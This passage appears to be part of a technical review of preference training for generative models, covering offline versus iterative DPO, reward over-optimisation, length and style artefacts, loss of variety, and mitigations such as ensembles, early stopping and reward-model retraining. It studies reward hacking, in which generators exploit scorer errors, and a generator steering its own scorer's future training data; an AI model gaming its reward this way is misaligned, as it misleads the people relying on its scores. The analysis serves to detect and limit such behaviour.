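The simplest argument for offline training is that it saves the time spent generating new samples each round. In Tu and colleagues' second experiment, generating solutions took 2 to 2.5 hours per round, while training on them took one hour. Sampling could take a larger share of the time for slower generators, such as those that produce long audio clips or video. Developers can also collect a fixed dataset once and reuse it to compare many training settings.

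Offline training is also easier to control. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly, and had to adjust the optimiser to prevent it. In some of their online mathematics runs with a fixed reference, response lengths collapsed and performance fell too. A fixed dataset stops a bad checkpoint from generating the next batch of training data, though it cannot prevent every such failure. It also lets people inspect the data before training begins.

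The third argument concerns the accuracy of the labels. Experts can judge a few thousand outputs carefully, and offline training uses their judgements directly. The loop has to train on a proxy's predictions instead, which may be much less accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' label-flipping test, the loop did far worse than offline DPO when the proxy had learned from very noisy labels. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that experts' time is best spent judging samples from the model about to be trained, rather than outputs from a much stronger or older one.

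Zhang and colleagues' own method tries to get the benefit of an explicit reward model without any new sampling. Preference distillation first trains a reward model on the fixed pairs. The reward model then estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the recorded winner really is better, and training mixes this estimate with the original label:

$$q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p,\qquad \mathcal{L}=-q\log\sigma(z)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-z)$$

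As before, $z$ is the number inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary DPO, whose loss keeps falling as $z$ grows. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\hat p=0.6$, the target $q$ is 0.8 and the loss is lowest at $z=1.4$. Training therefore stops raising $z$ at a lower value for close pairs than for clear ones. This addresses the problem of treating every label as certain, which also affects the loop.

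The comparison of the methods used the same 2.8-billion-parameter model and gold judge as the label-flipping test, with about 4,700 training prompts. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's responses and to the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Training | Against the starting model | Against the dataset's preferred responses | Hours |
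|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 0.92 |
| Preference distillation | 82.7% | 53.2% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, two rounds | 78.0% | 45.7% | Not reported |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 84.3% | 61.1% | 2.67 |

Zhang and colleagues describe distillation as comparable to iterative DPO, with 42% less training time. That is fair for the first comparison, but iterative DPO leads by almost 8 points in the second. There, distillation recovers less than half of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO, which suggests that fresh samples contribute something that a reward model alone does not. Iterative DPO pulled ahead of offline DPO only in the third round, although each round used only a third of the prompts.

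The order changed when 30% of the labels were flipped: distillation won 47.8% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses, against 41.6% for the loop and 32.3% for offline DPO. The loop turns each of the proxy's predictions into a definite winner, while distillation keeps the proxy's uncertainty by using soft labels. A loop could also use soft labels on fresh samples, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

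On larger models, the gains over offline DPO were smaller. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6% for Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1% for offline DPO, and 19.3% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.2%. These offline DPO figures came from another group's paper. Both models also scored lower on school mathematics than before preference training, with Mistral falling from 28.1 to 23.5 and Llama from 46.3 to 43.3, but offline DPO lowered their scores more.

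## How the model comes to exploit the proxy

With each round of new samples, the generator can also learn to exploit more of the scorer's mistakes. Reward hacking is a gain in proxy reward from features people do not value, such as padding in an answer or extra contrast in a picture. It can begin well before over-optimisation sets in and true quality starts to fall. For example, a chatbot may gain one point of proxy reward by answering better and another half point by padding its answers, and people will still prefer the new answers to its earlier ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use a stricter definition, under which hacking occurs only when higher-scoring outputs are worse by the true standard.

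Exploiting the scorer differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training examples. An overfitted generator gets higher scores on its training prompts than on new ones. A generator that exploits the scorer gets high scores on new prompts too, because the scorer makes the same mistakes there.

| | Proxy reward, training prompts | Proxy reward, new prompts | True quality, new prompts |
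|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Rises | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls |
| Over-optimisation | Rises | Rises | Falls |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. In overfitting, the measure is performance on a finite set of examples. In practice, it still matters whether a model is overfitting or exploiting a biased scorer, because adding prompts can fix only the overfitting.

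### How errors build up over rounds

A proxy reward is the true quality of an output plus an error. The sample with the highest score therefore tends to be better than average and also to have an error in its favour. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a sample with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid s]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)$$

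If true quality and scoring error have equal variances, then when a winner scores two points above average, one of those points reflects higher quality and the other reflects error, on average. Under this formula, stronger selection always improves true quality, though by less than it raises the score. Gao and colleagues point out that the formula therefore can't explain a fall in quality. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which its scores are less reliable.

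The loop produces such outputs by making rare samples common. Suppose 2% of a generator's clips have an artefact that always puts them at the top of the ranking. If each prompt gets five samples and training makes the generator reproduce the top-ranked clips exactly, the share of clips with the artefact rises to 10% after one round, 40% after two and 92% after three. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an output with a 2% probability has the highest proxy reward, mainly because of an irrelevant feature. The proxy there correlates positively with true quality before training because the overrated output is so rare.

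Many features vary by degree, and each round selects from samples in which these features are more extreme. If the correlation between a clip's score and its amount of bass is 0.5, the highest-scoring of five clips has, on average, 0.58 standard deviations more bass than a typical clip. If the generator learns to match the winners and the spread stays the same, five rounds add 2.9 standard deviations. The average clip then has more bass than all but about one in 500 of the original clips. The scorer may have been trained on almost no such clips, and so have had little chance to learn that they sound bad.

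The KL penalty determines how much a given error matters. If the proxy overrates an output $y$ by $b(y)$, the best generator under the proxy is related to the best generator under the true reward by

$$\pi_{\text{proxy}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{true}}(y)\,e^{b(y)/\beta}$$

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that the effect of the error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. Halving $\beta$ squares the factor $e^{b/\beta}$. A moving reference has a similar effect over several rounds, as described earlier.

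A bad output can also do harm without getting the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that, in reinforcement learning, giving a bad output a mediocre score can keep the generator near that output and slow its progress. A loop that pairs the best sample with the worst should be less vulnerable to this problem because it ignores the samples in the middle. In such a loop, scoring errors matter more at the top and bottom of the ranking.

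### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, the gold reward followed

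$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. The slope of the best-of-N curve is $\alpha-2\beta d$, which is zero at

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$. The KL divergence is then 6.25, which requires about 1,400 samples per prompt. At $d=5$, twice the peak distance, the gold reward is back to its starting level. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls more slowly, returning to its starting level at 2.7 times the peak distance.

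Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to $N=1{,}000$, then found that it correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward peaked at a larger KL divergence and reached a higher value. Increasing the generator's size to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from optimisation but hardly changed the KL divergence at the peak.

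If the reward model stays the same, all the rounds of a loop move along a single curve. Gao and colleagues assume that the distances $d$ from successive rounds add up. If the curve peaks at 2.5 and each of five rounds covers a distance of 1, the generator would pass the peak during the third round, and the last two rounds would only make it worse. Retraining the reward model between rounds, which the next section covers, changes this calculation.

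*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a language model trained repeatedly on samples filtered by a reward model. With the same number of samples in every round, performance improved at first and then declined. Performance alone can't show whether over-optimisation or overfitting caused the decline.

More preference data lets a proxy withstand more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward reached by optimising against each proxy grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.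 But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain.

They also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards, and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting generator cannot raise the limit. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this threshold for $K$ by only about 0.7.

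This rule probably does not apply directly to training. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed generator, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. Taken literally, the rule would require tens of billions of comparisons to make use of the KL divergence of 25 in the Anthropic run described earlier.

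### The same pattern in DPO

Offline DPO has no separate scorer, but the generator can still over-optimise its implicit reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries. They used DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

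With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, so repeated training on the same pairs can't explain the decline. IPO and larger models were less affected, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$.

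Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately the sum of a term that separates the winner from the loser and a penalty on the square of that separation. If both responses come from the current generator, the gradient of the penalty matches that of the KL divergence. If they come from an older checkpoint, the match gets worse as the generator moves away from that checkpoint, and the penalty can even make responses outside the data more likely. Reweighting the old samples to correct the mismatch reduced over-optimisation, especially when the penalty was weak.

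In a round-based loop, this restraint should be strongest just after sampling and weaken until the next round. But fresh samples do not remove the problem. The fully online runs of Tang and colleagues, described in the previous section, also peaked and then declined, because their proxy still had errors the model could exploit.

### Longer text, artefacts and sameness

The best-known way language models exploit a reward model is by writing longer answers. Longer answers are often more informative, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. Earlier sections described the same tendency in the training loop, both with implicit rewards and in online chat training.

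Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicts its implicit reward. The relationship was strongest in their smallest model and under tight KL limits. They suggest that a generator with little capacity, or little room to change, relies more on simple features. Part of the relationship may be arithmetic, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens and longer responses have more of them. The win rate still rose and then fell when they added a length penalty to DPO, so the generator must have been exploiting other features too.

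In image generators, exploitation often appears as a change in visual style. *iADD* (2026) reports that two reinforcement learning methods produced increasingly cartoonish, oversaturated pictures as the reward rose. However, Stable Diffusion 1.5 developed similar colours during Diffusion-DPO training on a fixed dataset, with no scorer choosing the samples. To check whether a scorer is responsible, developers can add the artefact to ordinary outputs and see whether their scores rise.

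Outputs can also become more alike. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that image models trained with the reinforcement learning methods DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO had unusually high scores from the reward model HPS-v2.1 but much less diversity, so a comparison based only on those scores would have ranked them best.

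### Why variety shrinks even with an accurate scorer

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a simpler loop that trains only on winners. In each round, the generator produces $K$ outputs, a Bradley–Terry choice selects one, and the next generator learns the distribution of the selected outputs exactly. As $K$ becomes large, the update approaches

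$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

After $t$ rounds, the result is the same as one round of KL-penalised optimisation with a coefficient of $1/t$. This is the same accumulation that a moving reference produces in DPO. For any $K$, the average of $e^r$ rises in each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest possible reward. The guaranteed improvement depends on how much the rewards differ, and this variation eventually disappears. In the limit, only outputs with the highest reward remain. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, so variety survives only where the reward is equal.

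Small differences in reward are enough to make a model's outputs much less varied. Suppose people like two styles of music equally, but the scorer gives one of them 0.1 more. If both start at 50%, the favoured style accounts for 52% of outputs after one round, 73% after ten and 99% after 50. In a text-to-audio model, this would happen separately for each prompt, so every request for the sound of rain might eventually produce nearly the same audio.

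Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with a flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and retrained the model on 2,500 selected ones. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, the model's outputs collapsed to airplanes. When the reward was instead the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely, which does not explicitly favour any class, the class proportions still became increasingly unequal. Adding real images kept the proportions roughly even while the reward still rose.

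Using more than one reward can also preserve variety. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) choose between two rewards at random before each selection. They prove that the generator can keep both groups of high-scoring outputs if outputs near the top of one reward score much lower on the other, and if all remaining outputs become less common in every round. For example, suppose the loop uses both rewards equally often, "near the top" means within 0.1 of the maximum, and the best outputs under one reward score about 2 points below the maximum on the other. Their formula then keeps each group's long-run share between 40% and 60%, though variety can still shrink within each group. Averaging the two rewards into one score would not guarantee that both groups remain, because the collapse result applies to any single fixed reward.

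### Pessimism's Paradox

Some developers run offline DPO before online training and use a strong KL penalty to keep the generator close to outputs that the scorer can judge accurately. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caution can make later reward hacking worse.

One experiment trained Qwen3-14B on the UltraFeedback chat dataset with offline DPO at three values of $\beta$, then trained each checkpoint on school mathematics problems with online reinforcement learning. The proxy reward was the average score of three smaller reward models, also trained on UltraFeedback, and the true reward was the share of correct answers.

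To compare the two rewards, Sahoo and colleagues divided each by the size of its starting value, then subtracted the true reward from the proxy. They call the difference the Goodhart gap. They measure damage by adding up the gap over the run, counting only the periods when it is positive.

| Offline $\beta$ | Cumulative damage | Disagreement among the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
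| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage rises with $\beta$, but three results would appear in this order by chance one time in six, so this test can't produce the reported $p<0.05$. Sahoo and colleagues give no measure of variation between repeated runs. The strength of the online penalty also depends on $\beta$, so the experiment can't separate the effects of offline and online caution.

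A more serious problem with the measure of damage is that it counts only periods when the gap was positive, and the gap was negative for most of the training. A negative gap means that the true reward had grown more than the proxy relative to their starting values. Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as the proxy overestimating performance, which is the reverse of their definition. At the lowest $\beta$, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because one of the starting values was close to zero.

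Their explanation also conflicts with their measurements. They argue that a strong offline penalty reduces the variety of responses, which moves the responses away from the reward models' training data. But entropy, a measure of variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three checkpoints, and responses from the checkpoint with the highest $\beta$ were the closest to the training data. The proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises with $\beta$, although the paper's proposition states the opposite.

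Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three values of $\beta$ and one family of models. It is still reasonable to ask whether offline caution affects later hacking, but this experiment gives developers little reason to weaken their offline penalty.

### Detecting exploitation

A rising proxy reward can't reveal hacking, because it rises whether the outputs improve or the generator exploits errors. A second metric helps only if its errors are different. Suppose the two metrics have errors of the same typical size, with correlation $\rho$. If true quality changes by $\Delta q$ and the proxy's error by $\Delta e$, then on average

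$$\Delta\text{proxy}=\Delta q+\Delta e,\qquad \Delta\text{second metric}=\Delta q+\rho\,\Delta e$$

If quality falls by 0.5 while the proxy's error grows by 1, the proxy rises by 0.5. A closely related metric with $\rho=0.9$ rises by 0.4, which seems to confirm the improvement, while a metric with independent errors falls by 0.5. The rise in TangoFlux's CLAP score is therefore weak evidence of better sound, even though it was computed with a different CLAP checkpoint.

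Researchers who train image models often use several checks. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) optimises an aesthetic score, then measures prompt matching with CLIPScore, human preference with ImageReward, and diversity by the distance between images. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) also tests rewards that were not used in training and plots reward against diversity. These checks are not always independent of the training reward. The aesthetic predictor uses image vectors from CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, so the two may share some errors. AI judges can also share a reward model's bias towards long answers, which is one reason to adjust win rates for length.

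Human comparisons give the most direct evidence, and they can be used to check a calibrated Bradley–Terry reward model. If the average reward has risen by 1, people should prefer the new output about 73% of the time. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, the improvement corresponds to a rise of just 0.2. The other 0.8 comes from errors in the reward, including those introduced by selecting outputs that scored high by chance. CLAP scores do not translate directly into win rates, so this calculation would first require a conversion fitted to human choices.

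Training statistics are much less useful. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between output quality and either training loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward. Average length, diversity and KL divergence are easy to track and can show when to inspect the outputs more closely. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, generators of different sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so a pilot run with a smaller generator and the same scorer might show when to start checking.

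An independent metric can also become unreliable if developers use it repeatedly to choose checkpoints or settings. Their choices then favour models that the metric scores too highly, just as training favours outputs that the proxy scores too highly. Listeners or readers who played no part in those choices can provide a fairer final test.

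## Limiting exploitation and retraining the reward model

Developers can limit exploitation without changing the reward model by stopping training early, penalising a known flaw or discounting uncertain scores. They can also retrain the reward model on new judgements of the generator's latest outputs. This takes more work but can correct the reward model's errors.

### Stopping early

If true quality rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak, but neither the proxy reward nor the loss shows where the peak is. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several language models with offline DPO. Win rates against the starting models rose for the first few epochs and then dropped. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss was not the best one,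 and win rates tended to be higher when evaluation loss was higher.

A stopping rule therefore needs comparisons that don't come from the scorer. For example, people can compare each round's outputs with the previous round's, and training can stop when the new checkpoint no longer wins. With about 400 votes, a 55% win rate is two standard errors away from a tie. Smaller improvements need far more votes. The last four rounds of TangoFlux together raised listeners' ratings of sound quality by 0.05 standard deviations, equivalent to winning about 51% of comparisons, which would take roughly 5,000 votes to confirm.

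Stopping at the peak also keeps any reward hacking that has already happened, such as padded answers or exaggerated contrast.

### Penalising length and rewarding variety

A penalty can target a flaw that developers already know about. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, add the difference in length between winner and loser to the number inside DPO's sigmoid:

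$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big]+\alpha\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and the reference model in each round is the newest checkpoint. With $\alpha=0.02$, if the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, the input to the sigmoid is already 2 before training changes the model. The pair therefore gets a weight of only 0.12, as if it were mostly learned. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.88, more than seven times as large.

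Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds, scoring responses with a fixed 34-billion-parameter reward model. The first round used existing responses and no length penalty. The first two results columns in the next table show win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% |
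| One round of DPO | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% |
| Three rounds, length penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% |

By the third round, responses were almost three times as long as GPT-4's without the penalty and about the same length with it. Even with the penalty, the score on school mathematics fell from 72.0 before training to 65.8, mostly in the second round. On Arena-Hard, one round of DPO did better than three rounds with or without the penalty, so the best number of rounds depends on the benchmark.

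The AlpacaEval results may also overstate the improvement. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's rankings, and GPT-4 also judged the results, so training could exploit biases that the two models share. A length penalty does not address these biases, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even verbosity is not the same as length.

An entropy term targets the loss of variety instead. Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2024), in *SEE-DPO*, add it to the usual objective with a weight of $\beta\gamma$, which changes the best generator to

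$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1/(1+\gamma)}\;e^{\,r(y)/(\beta(1+\gamma))}$$

At $\gamma=3$, the first factor flattens the reference model, so two outputs with probabilities of 90% and 10% get 63% and 37% instead. The second factor reduces the effect of the reward to a quarter, so a scoring error of $2\beta$ multiplies an output's odds by 1.6 instead of 7.4. It also reduces the effect of real differences in quality, so the term acts partly like a larger $\beta$.

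Shekhar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with D3PO, scoring images with PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. Without the entropy term, the scores kept rising late in training while the images became noisy and repetitive. The average pixel difference between images for the same prompt fell from 0.37 before training to 0.25. With the term, it fell to 0.31, so the term prevented about half of the drop.

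The ImageReward score, which training did not use, was 0.00 with the entropy term and −0.21 without it, but predicted aesthetic quality was lower with the term. Ten people who rated images from the best models also saw more variety, but little improvement in how well the images matched their prompts. Shekhar and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for their own version and left the baseline at its default settings, which may explain part of the gain. Flattening the reference is also risky because it makes outputs that the original model rarely produced more likely, and the scorer is probably least reliable on those.

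### Ensembles and pessimism

Disagreement among several scorers can reveal outputs on which any one score is unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same preference pairs with different random seeds. They then combined the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ in three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{uncertain}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i)$$

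Suppose four scorers give an output 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give another output 1.5. The first output has a higher mean (2 against 1.5), but a lower minimum score (1 against 1.5) and, with $\lambda=0.5$, a lower uncertainty-weighted score (0 against 1.5). The generator can therefore exploit a single faulty scorer much more easily under the mean than under the two pessimistic rules.

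The experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and some runs used training data with a quarter of the labels flipped. With best-of-N, neither pessimistic rule led to over-optimisation, even with 12,500 samples per prompt. With flipped labels, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than the average for single scorers, but optimising the ensemble's mean score still led to over-optimisation.

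Under PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent it. A single scorer needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Ensembles can't detect errors that all their members share. Coste and colleagues' reward models had the same training data and started from the same pretrained model, so they could all learn to overrate long answers, and their agreement would be mistaken for confidence. Running five scorers also takes five times the computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation by giving one network three output layers, and reports gold rewards similar to those from three separate models. However, because these ensemble members share most of their network, they are likely to share even more errors.

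If a loop builds preference pairs by ranking each output on its lowest score from any scorer, a good output can become the loser because the scorers disagree about it. A safer rule would keep a pair only if the winner's lowest score is above the loser's highest.

Barla and colleagues use a similar pessimistic gap in the theory behind their method, PEPO, which applies pessimism to the generator itself. PEPO splits a preference dataset into separate parts and trains one generator on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The generators share a frozen base model and differ only in a small set of added weights, so they need little extra memory. Leaving out a correction for each prompt, PEPO then samples from

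$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_\ell\,\pi_\ell(y\mid x)$$

In PEPO, a response is likely only if every generator gives it a high probability. If three generators give a response probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.02, its weight is the lowest of these, 0.02. To sample exactly, PEPO can draw a response from one generator and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability divided by that generator's own. The response in this example would be accepted 5% of the time if it were drawn from the first generator. Most of the experiments used a faster approximation that combines the generators at each token.

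Barla and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of prompts and responses, PEPO needs data covering only the responses a good generator would give. DPO's guarantee needs data covering every generator's responses, as Song and colleagues also found. In tests on UltraFeedback, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, while DPO's rose and then fell. PEPO beat the starting Llama model in 76.1% of comparisons, against 69.7% for DPO with an anchor term, each at its best epoch.

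PEPO is hard to use within the loop because it produces a sampling procedure instead of a single checkpoint. Barla and colleagues say it suits only the last step of training. Even there, splitting the data would not help against a biased scorer. If one scorer labelled all the pairs, its systematic errors would appear in every part of the data, and the generators would share them.

### Where new information comes from

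Labelling new samples with the same fixed scorer provides no evidence of the scorer's errors. Suppose it adds half a point to any clip with heavy bass. If people valued heavy bass by that amount, an accurate scorer would give the same labels, so no number of these labels can show whether the half point is an error. A new reward model trained on them would learn the same bias. TangoFlux uses the same CLAP checkpoint in all five rounds, so its 100,000 pairs contain no evidence of where CLAP is wrong.

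| Remedy | New information about quality |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | Independent comparisons, used only to choose a checkpoint |
| Length penalty | The developer's knowledge that the scorer overrates length |
| Entropy term | None, only the assumption that variety is worth keeping |
| Ensembles and PEPO | No new judgements, but disagreement shows where the existing ones leave quality uncertain |
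| Retraining on the scorer's own labels | None |
| Retraining on new judgements | Opinions of people or a stronger judge on the newest outputs |

Merging checkpoints and anchoring the generator to its own winning samples add no information about quality, but anchoring it to real recordings does. New judgements are especially useful because they cover the outputs the generator has started to favour, where any reward model errors it exploits should be most visible. Some speech systems collect human labels in every round and train the generator on them directly. Retraining the reward model instead allows a small number of judgements to inform the scores of many samples.

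### Retraining over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested several ways to retrain the proxy reward model, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, the latest 410-million-parameter generator wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy on these choices, then used PPO to train the generator against it for 6,000 steps. Some runs used a 160-million-parameter proxy instead. They ran one configuration with four random seeds and the rest with eight.

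| Choice in each round | Most robust option | How the alternatives did |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the proxy | All judgements so far | A fixed-size sample from all rounds did slightly better than the newest judgements alone |
| Proxy to optimise | Newest proxy, trained on all judgements | Combining proxies from all rounds added little at 70 million parameters and more at 160 million |
| Generator's starting weights | First fine-tuned model | Averaged weights improved steadily, while the newest checkpoint did worst |

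After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the generator's KL divergence from the starting model exceeded about 200. After four rounds, each restarted from the first fine-tuned model, the gold reward stayed positive regardless of which judgements the proxy had learned from. Pooling all the judgements gave the highest gold reward, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

Much of this advantage probably comes from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled proxy had about 4,000 labelled pairs and the others had 1,000. The experiment shows that keeping old judgements helps, but not that they are as useful as new ones, because Wolf and colleagues did not test a proxy trained on 4,000 new pairs from the latest generator.

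Restarting from the first fine-tuned model was robust because each round discarded any reward hacking the generator had learned but kept the judgements that exposed it. The generator also loses its progress, though, and has to relearn it in every round. Runs that continued from the newest checkpoint over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold rewards no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Their outputs had also become less varied, which leaves less for training to select from.

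Gains became small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the distributions became more alike as the generator approached responses like those the proxy was trained on, then moved apart as training continued. Average scores partly hid this mismatch. Retraining therefore extends the range over which a proxy is reliable, but long enough training can still take the generator outside that range.

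The lessons about data should carry over from PPO to DPO, because a reward model learns from judgements in the same way whichever loss trains the generator. The reasons to keep old judgements for training the reward model also differ from the reasons to replay old preference pairs for training the generator. A judgement that one answer is better than another remains true after the generator changes, even if training the generator on that pair no longer helps much.

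The case for restarting the generator may be weaker with DPO. Wolf and colleagues used a KL coefficient of only 0.0001, and some runs diverged about eight times as far as the Anthropic run described earlier. A short DPO round may do much less damage, and Dong and colleagues continued from the newest checkpoint without losing performance. But a long round with a moving reference could cause the same problem, so developers should check for over-optimisation before continuing from a checkpoint.

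In mathematics, Tu and colleagues retrained the scorer in their DPO loop with only about 7,500 queries to DeepSeek-V3 per round. In a one-round experiment, they also paired wrong solutions that the scorer had rated highly, as losers, with the highest-scoring correct solutions. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 62.8 to 64.0 but made almost no difference to two other models. The correct final answers provide new information by showing exactly where the scorer is wrong. Music and images have no correct answers to check against, but human judges could similarly look for bad outputs among the highest-scoring samples.

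### When the generator produces its scorer's training data

Retraining creates a feedback loop, because the generator's outputs determine what the next reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that ignoring this influence can lead to what they call alignment collapse, in which the generator fails to reach good outputs. Ordinary training moves the generator towards outputs that the current reward model overrates. New judgements then correct those scores, but by then the generator has moved on to other overrated outputs.

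They treat the loop as a game in which the generator moves first and the scorer responds by fitting judgements of its outputs. A change to the generator then affects its reward in two ways: it changes which outputs the generator produces, and it changes the scorer that will rate them. Standard training accounts only for the first. Including both is equivalent to maximising

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\bar g\cdot I(x,y)$$

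The influence vector $I(x,y)$ describes how the scorer's weights would shift if an output counted slightly more in the scorer's training data. $\bar g$ is the direction in weight space that raises the generator's average score fastest. Their product, the steering term, estimates how much producing the output would raise or lower the generator's future scores.

This term does not always favour honest behaviour. If judgements show that an output is overrated, correcting its score usually lowers the scores of similar outputs too, so the term discourages the generator from producing it. But the correction could instead raise the average score of the other outputs, and then the term would encourage the generator to produce the overrated one.

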